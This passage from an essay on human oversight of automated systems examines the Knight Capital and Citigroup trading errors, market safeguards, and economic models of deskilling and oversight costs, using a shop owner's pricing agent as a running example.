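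When the market opened, the eighth server filled the same orders over and over. The router sent out millions of its own orders for 212 customer orders and traded more than 397 million shares in 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but nothing linked that limit to the router. Their monitoring screen gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these trades came from.

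Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also still held Power Peg, so they began to repeat orders too.

Knight lost over $460 million, more than $10 million for each minute of the malfunction. It paid another $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as the first enforcement action under its market access rule.

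The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. It also found that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Repairing the router required them to understand code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. They could have disconnected it knowing only that it was trading far too much and that they were allowed to stop it.

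Knight had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system without considering how its other systems might send bad orders.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority traces a typing error through Citigroup's London trading systems. On a bank holiday morning, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. A tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly and typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, which made the basket worth $444 billion.

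The trader checked the value before going on, but the index price feed was down and the software used a price of −1 instead. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them.

At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were about "hard blocks", limits that a trader can't override, but most were about "soft blocks", which a trader can. The trader overrode all the soft ones without scrolling down. One of them concerned the basket's total value, which was what was wrong, but it showed only a message that the value couldn't be found because market data was missing. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

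Colleagues could still have caught the mistake. The team that normally watched the bank's own algorithmic orders was on leave and had handed over at 8:48 to a desk that mainly served outside clients. This desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and passed none of them on. Its staff were answering clients' questions about why the market was falling and calling others at the bank to find out. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, software used by another monitoring team filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem at 9:31, 20 minutes after it was over.

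The trader found the error after checking a separate risk system at 9:07. They expected it to show that the desk had an exposure of about $1.075 billion and would gain if prices rose. Instead it showed an $800 million exposure in the other direction, which was growing rapidly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30. An index of European shares had meanwhile fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the FCA and PRA together fined it about £61.6 million.

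| What became of the $444 billion | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped it before execution | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected it | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended it after selling began | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled it while it was still active | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold it | $1.4 billion |

Software limits stopped most of this, but neither the trader's approval clicks nor the two monitoring teams stopped any of it. The trader could cancel the rest only because the execution algorithm was spreading the sale over the whole day. With an algorithm like the one in the flash crash, there might have been much less left to cancel after 14 minutes.

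### Was lack of skill to blame?

Citigroup's trader recovered because they knew roughly what the position should be and saw that the real one was far from it. The shop owner may lose this kind of knowledge when her agent does the pricing. But the trader's expectations had also made the false −58,000,000 look right. Knowing what to expect helps people catch errors only if the figure they compare it with is accurate.

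Better knowledge would have helped at Knight too, since technicians who understood all eight servers wouldn't have removed the working code. But somebody at Knight knew enough about Power Peg to plan its deletion, and the technician who missed a server made an ordinary slip. The failure therefore doesn't show that the whole firm had been deskilled and had forgotten what its own software could do. The fund company in the flash crash also had experience of large sales, because it had carried out another one, more carefully, within the previous year.

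The design failures are easier to establish. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the bank hadn't introduced it in London. The FCA found that this block would have cancelled the entire order. London did limit each share in a basket to $2 billion, but with 349 shares, that could in theory let through nearly $700 billion. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup had also loosened an automatic check that suspended trading in a share after a 5% price move. It raised the threshold to 15% and didn't review it until after the incident.

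Staffing made matters worse, because the people covering for absent colleagues didn't normally monitor suspended orders from the bank's own desks. The number of warnings also made matters worse, because so many can cause approval fatigue. Automation bias is a weaker explanation, since the trader believed one number on the screen but dismissed hundreds of warnings from the same system.

In the flash crash, speed mattered more than skill. Nobody can follow 27,000 contracts changing hands in 14 seconds. Staff at the trading firms could judge the situation once they had a few minutes, which fits Bainbridge's view that people solve problems well when they aren't hurried.

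Deskilling may still occur on trading desks, but these incidents are poor evidence for it because missing limits, unread alerts and understaffing explain most of what happened.

### Do human traders still add anything?

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) is the only one of 13 registered US exchanges that still has human traders on a floor, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). It closed the floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19 and continued trading only electronically. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) uses the closure to measure what the floor traders contributed.

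They compared NYSE shares before and after the closure with similar shares on Nasdaq, which was electronic throughout. Siddiq and Zhang used the same difference-in-differences method to study freelancers.

By this comparison, the gap between buying and selling prices for NYSE shares, which is a cost to investors, widened. Pricing errors rose by 2% to 6% in relative terms, which doesn't mean that shares were mispriced by that much. In an early version of the paper, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, Brogaard and co-authors found the largest effects around the opening and closing auctions. They argued that trading is least routine at those times and so hardest to automate.

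Roesch gives two reasons the floor might help. People share information in person that electronic trading can't convey, and clients can give brokers some discretion. The researchers also studied two partial reopenings of the floor under different conditions and concluded that in-person contact was part of the explanation.

The timing weakens the comparison, because the floor closed during some of the most volatile weeks in the market's history. If the pandemic affected NYSE companies differently from Nasdaq companies, some of the difference attributed to the floor would be due to the pandemic. The closure was also short. The exchange reopened the floor on 26 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). Traders and their clients might have found other ways to share information if the floor had stayed closed longer.

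In *Vestigial Tails?*, Hu and Murphy (2020) studied the same closure and found that the NYSE's closing auction improved without the floor. Floor brokers had near-exclusive access to that auction in its last ten minutes. With the floor open, the information published before the auction was less accurate than Nasdaq's, and the closing prices were less efficient. The published version of the paper links these weaker results to large last-minute orders, which move the closing price in a way that tends to reverse afterwards.

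The two studies use different measures, so both could be right. Floor brokers might make trading smoother for much of the day while their special access distorts the final price. If so, the harm would come from the access the exchange grants them, not from their judgement. An algorithm with the same access might do as much damage.

Neither study is about supervision. Floor traders take part in the market and don't watch over other people's algorithms, so their value is weak evidence of whether a human monitor would catch an error like Citigroup's. The remaining floor work is also becoming more automated. Since 29 August 2025, floor brokers have used only outside software that automates the entry of D-Orders, one of the main kinds of order in the closing auction, according to Lichoulas (2025), in *NYSE Closing Auction*.

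### From approving trades to setting limits

Regulators responded to automated trading mainly by requiring limits that work without anyone's attention. The CFTC explained why in its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments*, noting that traditional safeguards relied on human judgement and speed, whereas automated systems could act many times faster than any person.

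In the United States, the central requirement is the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade with their own money or for customers. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, that are obviously wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

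The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error he didn't notice, said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Staff had mostly checked that existing controls worked, without asking what would happen if the router failed. The SEC could punish Knight under the rule, but the rule hadn't led anyone at the firm to think of the missing control.

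An AI agent that traded through a US broker would face the same limits, since the rule covers customers who direct their own trading. The limits would protect the market better from absurdly large orders than from foolish orders of ordinary size. The customer also couldn't tell from them whether the agent had understood her goal.

Exchanges also limit price movements. After the flash crash, the SEC approved circuit breakers that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. A later system, called limit up-limit down, prevents trades outside a band of permitted prices. The SEC also banned stub quotes, as SIFMA (2020), a trade association for the securities industry, explains. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, must now keep their quotes reasonably close to the current price.

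Trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, safeguards against a sell-off kept many NYSE shares from trading at the opening, including nearly half of those held by exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share. With so many of the underlying shares not trading, the funds' prices fell rapidly and set off 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The delayed openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly although those shares opened on time. Still, as with the firms' pauses in 2010, a safeguard that made sense for one part of the market left another part without buyers or prices.

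European rules put more emphasis on staff. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to employ enough people with the skills and technical knowledge to manage their systems. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk-control function must both monitor it in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Firms must also have a kill function that lets them cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

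Citigroup had much of this on paper: traders, a monitoring desk and an independent team with its own alert system. A trader could also cancel an order, though it took several attempts. A rule can more easily require a firm to employ skilled people than ensure that they are at work on a bank holiday and watching the right screen.

Testing has similar gaps. The PRA requires firms to test and monitor their trading systems properly, and it faulted Citigroup for testing each system separately without following an order through all of them. The false price of −1 came from a missing outside feed, and it mattered because the trader relied on the result before sending the order to another system. An end-to-end test with the feed switched off might have revealed the danger. Such tests would be harder to design for an AI agent that chooses its own procedure, because the testers wouldn't know in advance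 which systems it would use.

Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup added a hard block on baskets above $4 billion in London, cut the limit for each share from $2 billion to $250 million and restored the 5% price check. The new basket limit is still nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell. It has to be high enough for the desk's largest legitimate trades, so Citigroup still depends on someone noticing expensive errors that fall below it.

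Human control of trading has moved away from approving individual trades. People now decide what a system may do, watch for signs of trouble and stop it if they see any. This still takes skill, because somebody has to know that a 15% threshold is too loose, or that a limit on each share must be combined with a limit on the total.

### What carries over to shops and shoppers?

The shop owner could easily make Citigroup's mistake with limits. She lets her agent spend up to £500 a week with each supplier, so with twelve suppliers it could spend £6,000 a week without breaking her rule. She also needs a limit on total spending that blocks orders automatically, which Knight's $2 million limit did not do.

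She can also learn from how Citigroup's trader caught the error. If she expects the agent to spend about £900 this week and looks at her bank account, a payment of £4,000 will stand out even if the agent's own report looks fine. This works best if she makes her estimate before she looks, and checks it against a source other than the agent.

The shop owner usually has more time than a trading firm to catch a problem, but the extra time helps only if she checks. Citigroup's trader found the problem within 15 minutes because they were at their desk checking their position. The shop owner gave the work to an agent partly so that she wouldn't have to watch it this closely.

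Other parts of the financial system have no close equivalent in ordinary shopping. A share has a current market price that everyone can see, so an exchange can define a suspicious move as 10% in five minutes. There is no such benchmark for a kettle, so a 30% discount may be a mistake or a sale. Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone, but nobody can pause all the shops that sell heaters until their pricing agents' prices stabilise.

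The rules for trading firms assume an organisation with separate people to trade, monitor and test. An owner working alone would have to do all three jobs, and so would a shopper with an agent on her phone. Trading rules also require a broker, who passes a trader's orders to the exchange, to block certain orders whether or not the customer asked for a limit. A marketplace or payment company could do the same for shopping agents, but it would protect the customer only from errors it could recognise, such as the same order sent forty times.

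The trading failures were also unusually easy to see. Knight's staff noticed the growing position almost at once, and many people in Europe's financial industry were asking why the market had fallen while Citigroup's order was still running. An agent that pays £31 for a £28 heater would not set off an alarm, because the £3 difference is well within any limit the owner would set.

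## Why might firms and users let skills decline?

The shop owner could maintain her skill at pricing by setting some prices herself every week. This would take part of her Sunday evening, and the agent would usually do it better, so she might reasonably decide that the skill isn't worth the trouble. In firms with hundreds of employees, the person who makes this choice is often not the one who loses the skill.

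Several economists have recently modelled the choice to let skills decline. Their conclusions follow from stated assumptions, and most of the numbers are illustrative. The models concern workers and decision-makers in general, not people who supervise shopping or trading agents. But they show when it makes sense to let a skill decline, and when doing so harms someone who had no say in the decision.

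### Keeping a worker in reserve

Singh and colleagues study a firm that gives a task to an AI system and keeps a worker as the fallback. One of their examples is Google, where AI now generates about three-quarters of new code and engineers approve it. They distinguish the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). A pricing agent that sets excellent prices but crashes every tenth day is capable but unreliable.

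Singh and colleagues' model has two periods, and in each the firm decides how much of the work to route through the worker, which they call engagement. When the AI works, it does the task better than the worker, so engagement lowers current output. When the AI fails, the worker has to do the task alone. The worker's skill declines if the AI does everything and can grow if the worker stays involved. The model assumes that people learn most from a system that sometimes works and sometimes fails, because they need both good output to learn from and practice working without the system.

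If workers can't move to another employer, the firm engages them only to have a competent substitute when the AI fails. In the last period it has no future to prepare for, so it leaves everything to the AI. In the first period, it decides how skilled a substitute it needs and engages each worker just enough to reach that level, if possible. The least skilled workers get the most practice because they have the most room to improve and because, under the model's assumptions, each further gain in skill raises a worker's wage by more than the last.

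A firm that expects the AI to become more reliable wants to keep less worker skill in reserve. Future gains in the AI's capability don't affect how much skill the firm wants to keep, because that skill will matter only when the AI is off.

A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain. In one illustration, Singh and colleagues set the learning rate at 0.5 and the erosion rate at 0.3. A worker whose AI fails 45% of the time then has to be involved in about 57% of the work to avoid getting worse. If the AI fails 5% of the time, the worker has to be involved in about 92%. How much output a firm loses by involving workers this much depends on how far their involvement changes the result.

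### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the shop owner's agent handles 90% of orders correctly when it is working, but stops working 5% of the time. Her assistant, working unaided, handles 60% correctly. These numbers are invented.

She considers routing 20% of the orders through him. Whenever the agent is working, this would lower output on those orders from 0.9 to 0.6, so expected output would fall by 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.057.

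Suppose this practice keeps his skill at 0.6, and without it his skill would fall to 0.3. In the next period he will be needed 5% of the time, so the benefit of the practice is 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.015. The cost is nearly four times the benefit, so an owner who looks only one period ahead will let his skill decline.

Looking further ahead might change her mind if one spell of practice preserved his skill for good. Saving 0.015 in each of four later periods would total 0.060, just enough to repay the 0.057 cost. But skills generally need upkeep, so it is more realistic that he would have to keep practising. She would then pay 0.057 every period to save 0.015, and the cost would exceed the saving however many periods she counted.

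The practice could also be worth its cost if harm to other people is counted. The 0.015 includes only the shop's lost output. Suppose the shop supplies heaters to a care home, and each unit of output lost during a failure harms the residents 2.8 times as much as it harms the shop. The practice would then prevent total harm of 0.057, which equals its cost. The owner still wouldn't pay for it unless she cared about the residents or had to compensate them.

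The result depends heavily on how often the agent fails. If it fails one time in six, practice costs 0.05 and saves the same amount. If it fails 1% of the time, practice costs about 0.059 and saves 0.003, a ratio of about twenty to one.

Letting the skill decline may then be the right decision. The shop's average output is 0.894 with an agent that fails 1% of the time and an assistant whose skill has fallen to 0.3, compared with 0.828 with the original agent and an assistant who keeps practising. But an average doesn't show how bad a particular failure could be. If the agent breaks down for a whole week in November, the shop may lose customers for good, and the calculation doesn't include that loss.

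The example is simpler than Singh and colleagues' model. One simplification that matters a lot is the assumption that any order routed through the assistant is handled at his standard. In their model, a worker's involvement pulls output only part of the way from the AI's level down to his own, and in one illustration just 5% of the way. At that rate, the practice would lose about 0.003 and save 0.015, so the owner would keep her assistant in practice. The example also ignores wages and treats future output as worth as much as today's, and the drop from 0.6 to 0.3 is arbitrary.

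### When workers can leave

Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. Both pay the same wage for the same skill, so workers choose between them partly by what they would learn. A firm now has another reason to keep people involved, because a job that builds skill attracts applicants.

This can reverse which workers get the practice. The firm loses less output by engaging people who are already nearly as good as the AI. These workers also value more skill the most, since the model assumes that wages rise ever more steeply with skill. A retailer competing for staff might therefore keep its best buyers in practice and have its weakest ones just approve the AI's choices.

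Competition for workers also changes the effect of better AI. A more capable system leads firms to engage workers more, because the workers have more to learn from it. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement. In one illustration, engagement was highest when the AI failed about half the time. An agent trusted to run a shop would need to fail much less often, and when failures are already rare, the model mostly predicts that further gains in reliability reduce engagement.

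Workers take their skills with them when they leave. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms therefore have little reason to pay for training that is equally useful to their competitors. Singh and colleagues find the same result when workers don't much care what a job teaches them, but firms may invest more if workers care a lot.

Of two identical firms, one may train its workers while the other hires workers the first has trained. In Singh and colleagues' example, the firm that trains nobody earns more, 7.73 per worker against 7.47. But they assume that the AI fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second. The example therefore shows that free-riding is possible, but it is weak evidence about firms with dependable agents.

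### A trade-off or a trap?

Letting a skill decline is a rational trade-off when whoever decides knows what will be lost, bears the loss and prefers the gain. It is a market failure when part of the loss falls on people whose interests the decision-maker doesn't take into account, and the result leaves them worse off than an available alternative would.

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, built a model that can produce both. Someone with skill S does a share u of her work with AI, and her output is

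(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first part is what she produces herself. In the second, α is what the AI contributes regardless of the user's skill, and βS is what it contributes because a skilled person is directing it. The term γu reflects that each further use of AI adds less value than the last, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. A template for product descriptions has a high α and a low β, while an AI system that helps an experienced buyer negotiate with suppliers has a low α and a high β.

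A user's skill moves gradually towards a level set by how much of her work she still does herself. Someone who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential skill.

The table applies these formulas to a case where the AI helps everyone equally. Potential skill, α, β and γ are all 1, and skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3 a year. The worker discounts future output by 10% a year, as Caosun and Aral assume for someone planning a ten-year career. The manager, who expects to stay for three years, discounts it by 33% a year.

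| | No AI | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 0% | 12.5% | 26% |
| Output just after adoption | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Skill in the long run | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Output in the long run | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Total value to the worker | 10.00 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

According to Caosun and Aral, a worker who decides for herself how to use AI produces more at first, but after about seven years her output falls below its level before AI and stays there. They call this lasting drop a steady-state loss. The trade-off is still rational, because the early gains are worth more to her than the later losses.

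The manager's choice leaves the worker worse off than if AI had never arrived, which Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap. Output under the manager's policy stays above its old level for about four and a half years, so a manager who leaves after three sees only the gains. In this case the worker's total loss is just 0.3%, and different numbers could make it larger or remove it. The model also measures the worker's welfare by her output, as if she were paid for everything she produced.

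The trap can also arise when the manager is as patient as the worker but ignores what the worker's skill is worth outside the firm. A programmer has more reason to resist work that erodes her skill in a city with many employers, where she can use it to get another job, than in a town with one large employer.

Skill loss can go further when the AI helps weak workers more than strong ones (β below 1). Beginners then use it more, learn less and come to need it more, while experienced workers use it less and stay in practice. If this effect is strong enough, beginners in the model lose all their skill and experienced workers reach their full potential. A slightly less patient manager can then cause a worker who would have reached full potential to lose all skill instead. This total loss is an extreme result of assuming that a person who does nothing unaided eventually forgets everything, whereas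 the accountants who relied on software had forgotten several routines but not their whole profession.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the argument to whole organisations, which bear a later cost that the paper calls the "adaptability tax". The manager who causes this cost isn't making a mistake by her own standards. She sees lower wage bills and higher output, and she can't tell from the wage bill whether the firm is still training successors. In the paper's calculations without apprenticeships, the savings are more than ten times the measurable part of the tax when both are valued at the manager's discount rate.

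By these definitions, the shop owner can't fall into the trap on her own, because she decides how much to use her agent and the skill she loses is hers. But Caosun and Aral assume that the decision-maker foresees the decline, and the shop owner may not have thought about it. If she would have used the agent less had she known, she has made a mistake, which is neither a trade-off nor a market failure. She could correct it once somebody told her, whereas a manager told about the worker's future would also need a reason to care about it.

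### Why checking gets more expensive

Firms also have to pay for workers' attention. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI improves and errors become rarer, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

In an invented example, a clerk checks the orders an agent proposes, and each check takes effort that he values at £1. The firm can see whether an order turned out right, but not whether he read it, so it pays him a bonus for every correct order.

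If the agent gets one order in ten wrong, careful checking raises the clerk's chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least £10 to make the effort worthwhile. If the agent gets one order in a hundred wrong, the bonus has to be at least £100. The firm then pays the bonus on almost every order, although nearly all of those orders would have been right without the clerk's checking.

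If a wrong order costs the firm £500 and one order in a hundred is wrong, checking saves an average of £5 per order and takes £1 worth of effort, so it is worth doing. But the firm won't pay £100 to save £5, so the checking doesn't happen, even though both sides could gain from it. Skipping the check is therefore a failure of incentives rather than a sensible saving.

The problem depends on what the firm can observe. A bonus of £100 for each error caught would cost only about £1 an order, but to pay it the firm would have to tell real errors from false alarms.

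The firms Bastani and Cachon describe have other options, according to Wharton. They may delay adopting better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Oversight costs less when an AI is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, because people know where to look for mistakes. An agent that always priced kettles well and often mispriced camping stoves would be easier to supervise than one that made the same number of mistakes at random.

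The shop owner doesn't need to pay herself a bonus to check orders, so she doesn't face the contracting problem. She would check an order if doing so took £1 of her time and saved her £5 on average. If the agent improved to one error in a thousand orders, checking would save only 50p, and she would be right to stop unless some errors could ruin her.

An experiment supports the assumption that people put in less effort as AI gets better. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes the writer Ethan Mollick's account of the study, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters judged 44 job applicants' mathematical ability. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The study didn't test how much money would have kept them careful.

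### When a whole trade relies on a few experts

A firm that stops training people can still hire people trained elsewhere. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, compares this to overgrazing a shared pasture. A firm that replaces its junior posts with AI keeps all the savings, while every firm that later needs an experienced person shares the cost. Firms that keep training beginners have higher costs than their rivals and may lose the people they train.

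Nobody notices the decline in skills at first, because the existing experts are still there to correct the AI. A shortage of experts appears when they retire. Hiring can't solve it, since recruitment moves experts between firms without adding to their number.

The argument applies only where beginners learn by doing work that AI can take over, and where they couldn't learn as well in a classroom. Junior buyers and analysts might fit, but Lovett thinks nurses and builders are less exposed because they learn largely through physical practice. He describes the loss of expertise across a profession as something he predicts, not something anyone has yet observed. He also cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities often manage shared resources successfully, so the decline isn't inevitable.

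*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes the economist Enrique Ide's model of the loss of apprenticeship. When firms in the model automate entry-level tasks, beginners work less with experts and miss out on knowledge that is hard to write down. This can reduce growth in the long run. In the shop, the assistant might never hear why the owner stopped buying from a particular supplier, because they no longer go through the orders together.

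### How shared knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu and his co-authors worry about a wider loss. Their working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, models a community whose members all learn from one another.

In the model, a good decision takes both general and specific knowledge, and specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. For a shopkeeper who sells heaters, general knowledge includes how heaters work and which safety marks matter. Specific knowledge concerns her own case, such as what her customers will pay.

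Learning takes effort and produces both kinds of knowledge. Suppose the shop owner tests several heaters to decide which to stock. She learns which would suit her customers, and also that one maker's thermostats tend to fail. If she posts the thermostat finding on a sellers' forum, other shopkeepers benefit. But she did the testing for her own shop and doesn't count their benefit when deciding how much effort to put in.

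Her agent then starts telling her which heater to stock. In the basic model, the agent advises only on individual cases and adds nothing to general knowledge. The better its advice, the less reason she has to test heaters herself. She may be better off today, but the forum gets one fewer post, and thousands of other sellers are making the same choice.

General knowledge also goes out of date. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it by its precision, X. If everyone's effort adds E in one period, and changes in the world add uncertainty D, the next period's precision X′ is given by

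1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + D

The invented values X = 1, E = 1 and D = 0.5 give 1/X′ = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so new learning exactly replaces what goes out of date. If agents cause effort to fall to 0.5, precision drops to about 0.86 in the next period. If effort then stayed at 0.5, precision would eventually settle at about 0.78. But people who know less in general gain less from investigating their own case, so they make even less effort and knowledge falls further.

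Whether knowledge stops falling depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The elasticity of effort measures this response as the percentage by which effort changes when the reward for it changes by 1%. If this elasticity is below 4, knowledge settles at a lower but positive level. Better agents reduce that level, but there is no accuracy threshold at which knowledge suddenly collapses.

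If the elasticity is above 4, a community's general knowledge has a tipping point. A community that starts above it keeps most of its knowledge, while one that starts below it gradually loses it all. More accurate agents raise the tipping point. Beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge falls towards zero wherever the community started.

With an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for effort would reduce effort by about a third, which is a strong response. The elasticity needed for a collapse also depends on how closely private and shared learning go together. If private effort can fall a long way before shared learning does, the elasticity has to be even higher.

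### Could agents be too accurate?

Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under a technical condition, people's long-run welfare rises with the accuracy of agents up to a single best level and then falls. Moving from bad advice to good advice helps people a lot, but moving from very good to nearly perfect advice helps them little. Meanwhile, the damage from losing general knowledge grows as less of it remains.

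Even when the elasticity is below 4, welfare falls towards zero as accuracy increases without limit. This conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge. The assumption reasonably describes a doctor who has a patient's symptoms but knows no medicine. It fits shopping badly, because a customer whose agent picks a good heater will be warm even if she doesn't know how it works.

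Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator could limit the accuracy of agents' advice by adding random noise to it. If general knowledge had already run low, the regulator would first suppress all advice so that people had to learn for themselves again. Once knowledge had recovered, the regulator would allow advice only up to the best level of accuracy. If the available AI was below that level, no limit would be needed.

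The proposal has serious weaknesses. Acemoglu and colleagues judge a policy by average welfare over an unlimited future, so losses during a temporary ban don't affect their result, however long the ban lasts. But people who needed good advice during the ban would be worse off. A patient might die from bad medical advice, even if a shopkeeper could get through a few years of worse buying decisions.

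A regulator would also have to know the best level of accuracy. In the model, when knowledge is shared very widely and the elasticity is above 4, that level is more than 80% of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. A regulator who overestimated the best level by 25% could therefore set the limit past the point of collapse. Nobody has measured the quantities needed to estimate the best level for any real market.

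People might not respond as the model requires, either. In the model, users know exactly how accurate their advice is and work harder when it gets worse. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study made better decisions with weaker AI, which gives this some support. But many people who supervise agents approve requests without reading them. If the shop owner kept following her agent after a regulator had made its advice less accurate, she would have worse stock and know no more about heaters.

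AI might also create general knowledge itself. The basic model rules this out, but Acemoglu and colleagues allow it in an extension, citing systems that learned Go or searched for mathematical proofs, where a computer can check the answer. Knowledge then no longer falls to zero, though more accurate agents still reduce it. In another extension, AI helps people pool what they have learned. Knowledge is still lost if this pooling improves slowly enough as agents become more accurate.

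In the model, better sharing is a more attractive remedy than a worse agent because it always raises welfare and makes a collapse less likely without giving anyone worse advice. For the sellers, better sharing could mean an improved forum.

### Which assumptions have evidence behind them?

All these models depend on people losing skill, or failing to gain it, when AI does the work. The evidence for this is stronger for learners than for experienced workers. For the latter, Caosun and Aral cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose judgement dulled as they used AI, which the study's researchers called "intuition rust". None of this evidence establishes the exact formulas the models use. An experienced buyer might lose skill quickly at first and then level off, or keep most of it for years, and her best choice would differ in each case.

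Singh and colleagues assume that people learn most from an AI that fails fairly often, but this assumption has less support. When they tested versions in which people learn only from watching the AI work, or only from practising when it fails, the finding that engagement peaks at intermediate reliability weakened or disappeared.

Managers plausibly care less about the distant future than workers do, but the three-year and ten-year horizons are illustrations. Managers seem to be aware of the problem. Singh and colleagues cite a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already observed deskilling, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. These opinions don't measure how much skill anyone has lost, but they suggest that any neglect isn't entirely due to ignorance.

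The best evidence on shared knowledge comes from websites. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to AI for help. People also read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These declines support the claim that private AI advice can reduce public contributions. They don't show that programmers as a group know less, because some of the missing questions may have been ones the site had already answered many times. They also don't show whether the elasticity of effort is above 4, and the threat of collapse depends on that number.

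Lovett cites studies from the United States, Britain and Germany as early signs that entry-level work is being disrupted in the occupations most exposed to AI. If firms are hiring fewer beginners, fewer people will be able to learn on the job. But hiring can fall for other reasons, and a drop in junior posts takes years to cause a shortage of experts. Employers could change how they train people in the meantime.

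Singh and colleagues' main prediction would be easier to test. A researcher would need records of which tasks a firm gave to AI and to each worker, and where the workers went next. If firms in places with many competing employers kept their strongest workers in practice, and firms with little competition for workers did so mainly for their weakest, that would be good evidence for the model.

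## When does human control make results worse?

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes that organisations ask whether the person supervising an AI system could still do the job without it, and whether anyone is maintaining that ability. By this strict standard, the shop owner should keep pricing kettles by hand indefinitely. That would waste her time if she no longer needs the skill, and it could cost her money if the agent's prices are better than hers.

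### Which skills are worth keeping?

People have given up plenty of skills without much regret. Calculators weakened people's mental arithmetic, as the World Economic Forum points out, but few people are worse off because they can't do long division in their heads. Practising a skill also takes time that could be spent learning another. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that a retailer's buyers could leave the allocation of stock to an algorithm and spend more time negotiating with suppliers or looking for new products. The shop owner might earn more by doing either than by repricing torches, though she might instead spend the time on less valuable work, such as email.

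Losing a skill matters only if the user will need it when the agent fails, needs it to notice that the agent is serving her badly, or values it for its own sake.

She could relearn in ten minutes how to enter prices on her website, so she doesn't need to practise that. She does need to practise restocking for Christmas, because if the agent fails in November, she won't have time to relearn it. Knowing roughly what heaters cost helps her notice when the agent overpays. She may also enjoy haggling with suppliers, and only she can say how much that is worth to her.

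Noticing bad service usually takes less skill than doing the whole job. Citigroup's trader caught a huge error by knowing roughly what the position should be. The owner can see that £31 is too much for a heater without being able to price her whole stock. So the World Economic Forum's standard is too strict for many tasks.

The test requires her to guess how the agent might fail, and she may guess wrong, which is a reason to be more careful with skills that take years to rebuild. A firm applying the test to its employees should also consider what the skill is worth to those employees and to its customers.

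### When people and AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments compared people alone, AI alone and the two together.

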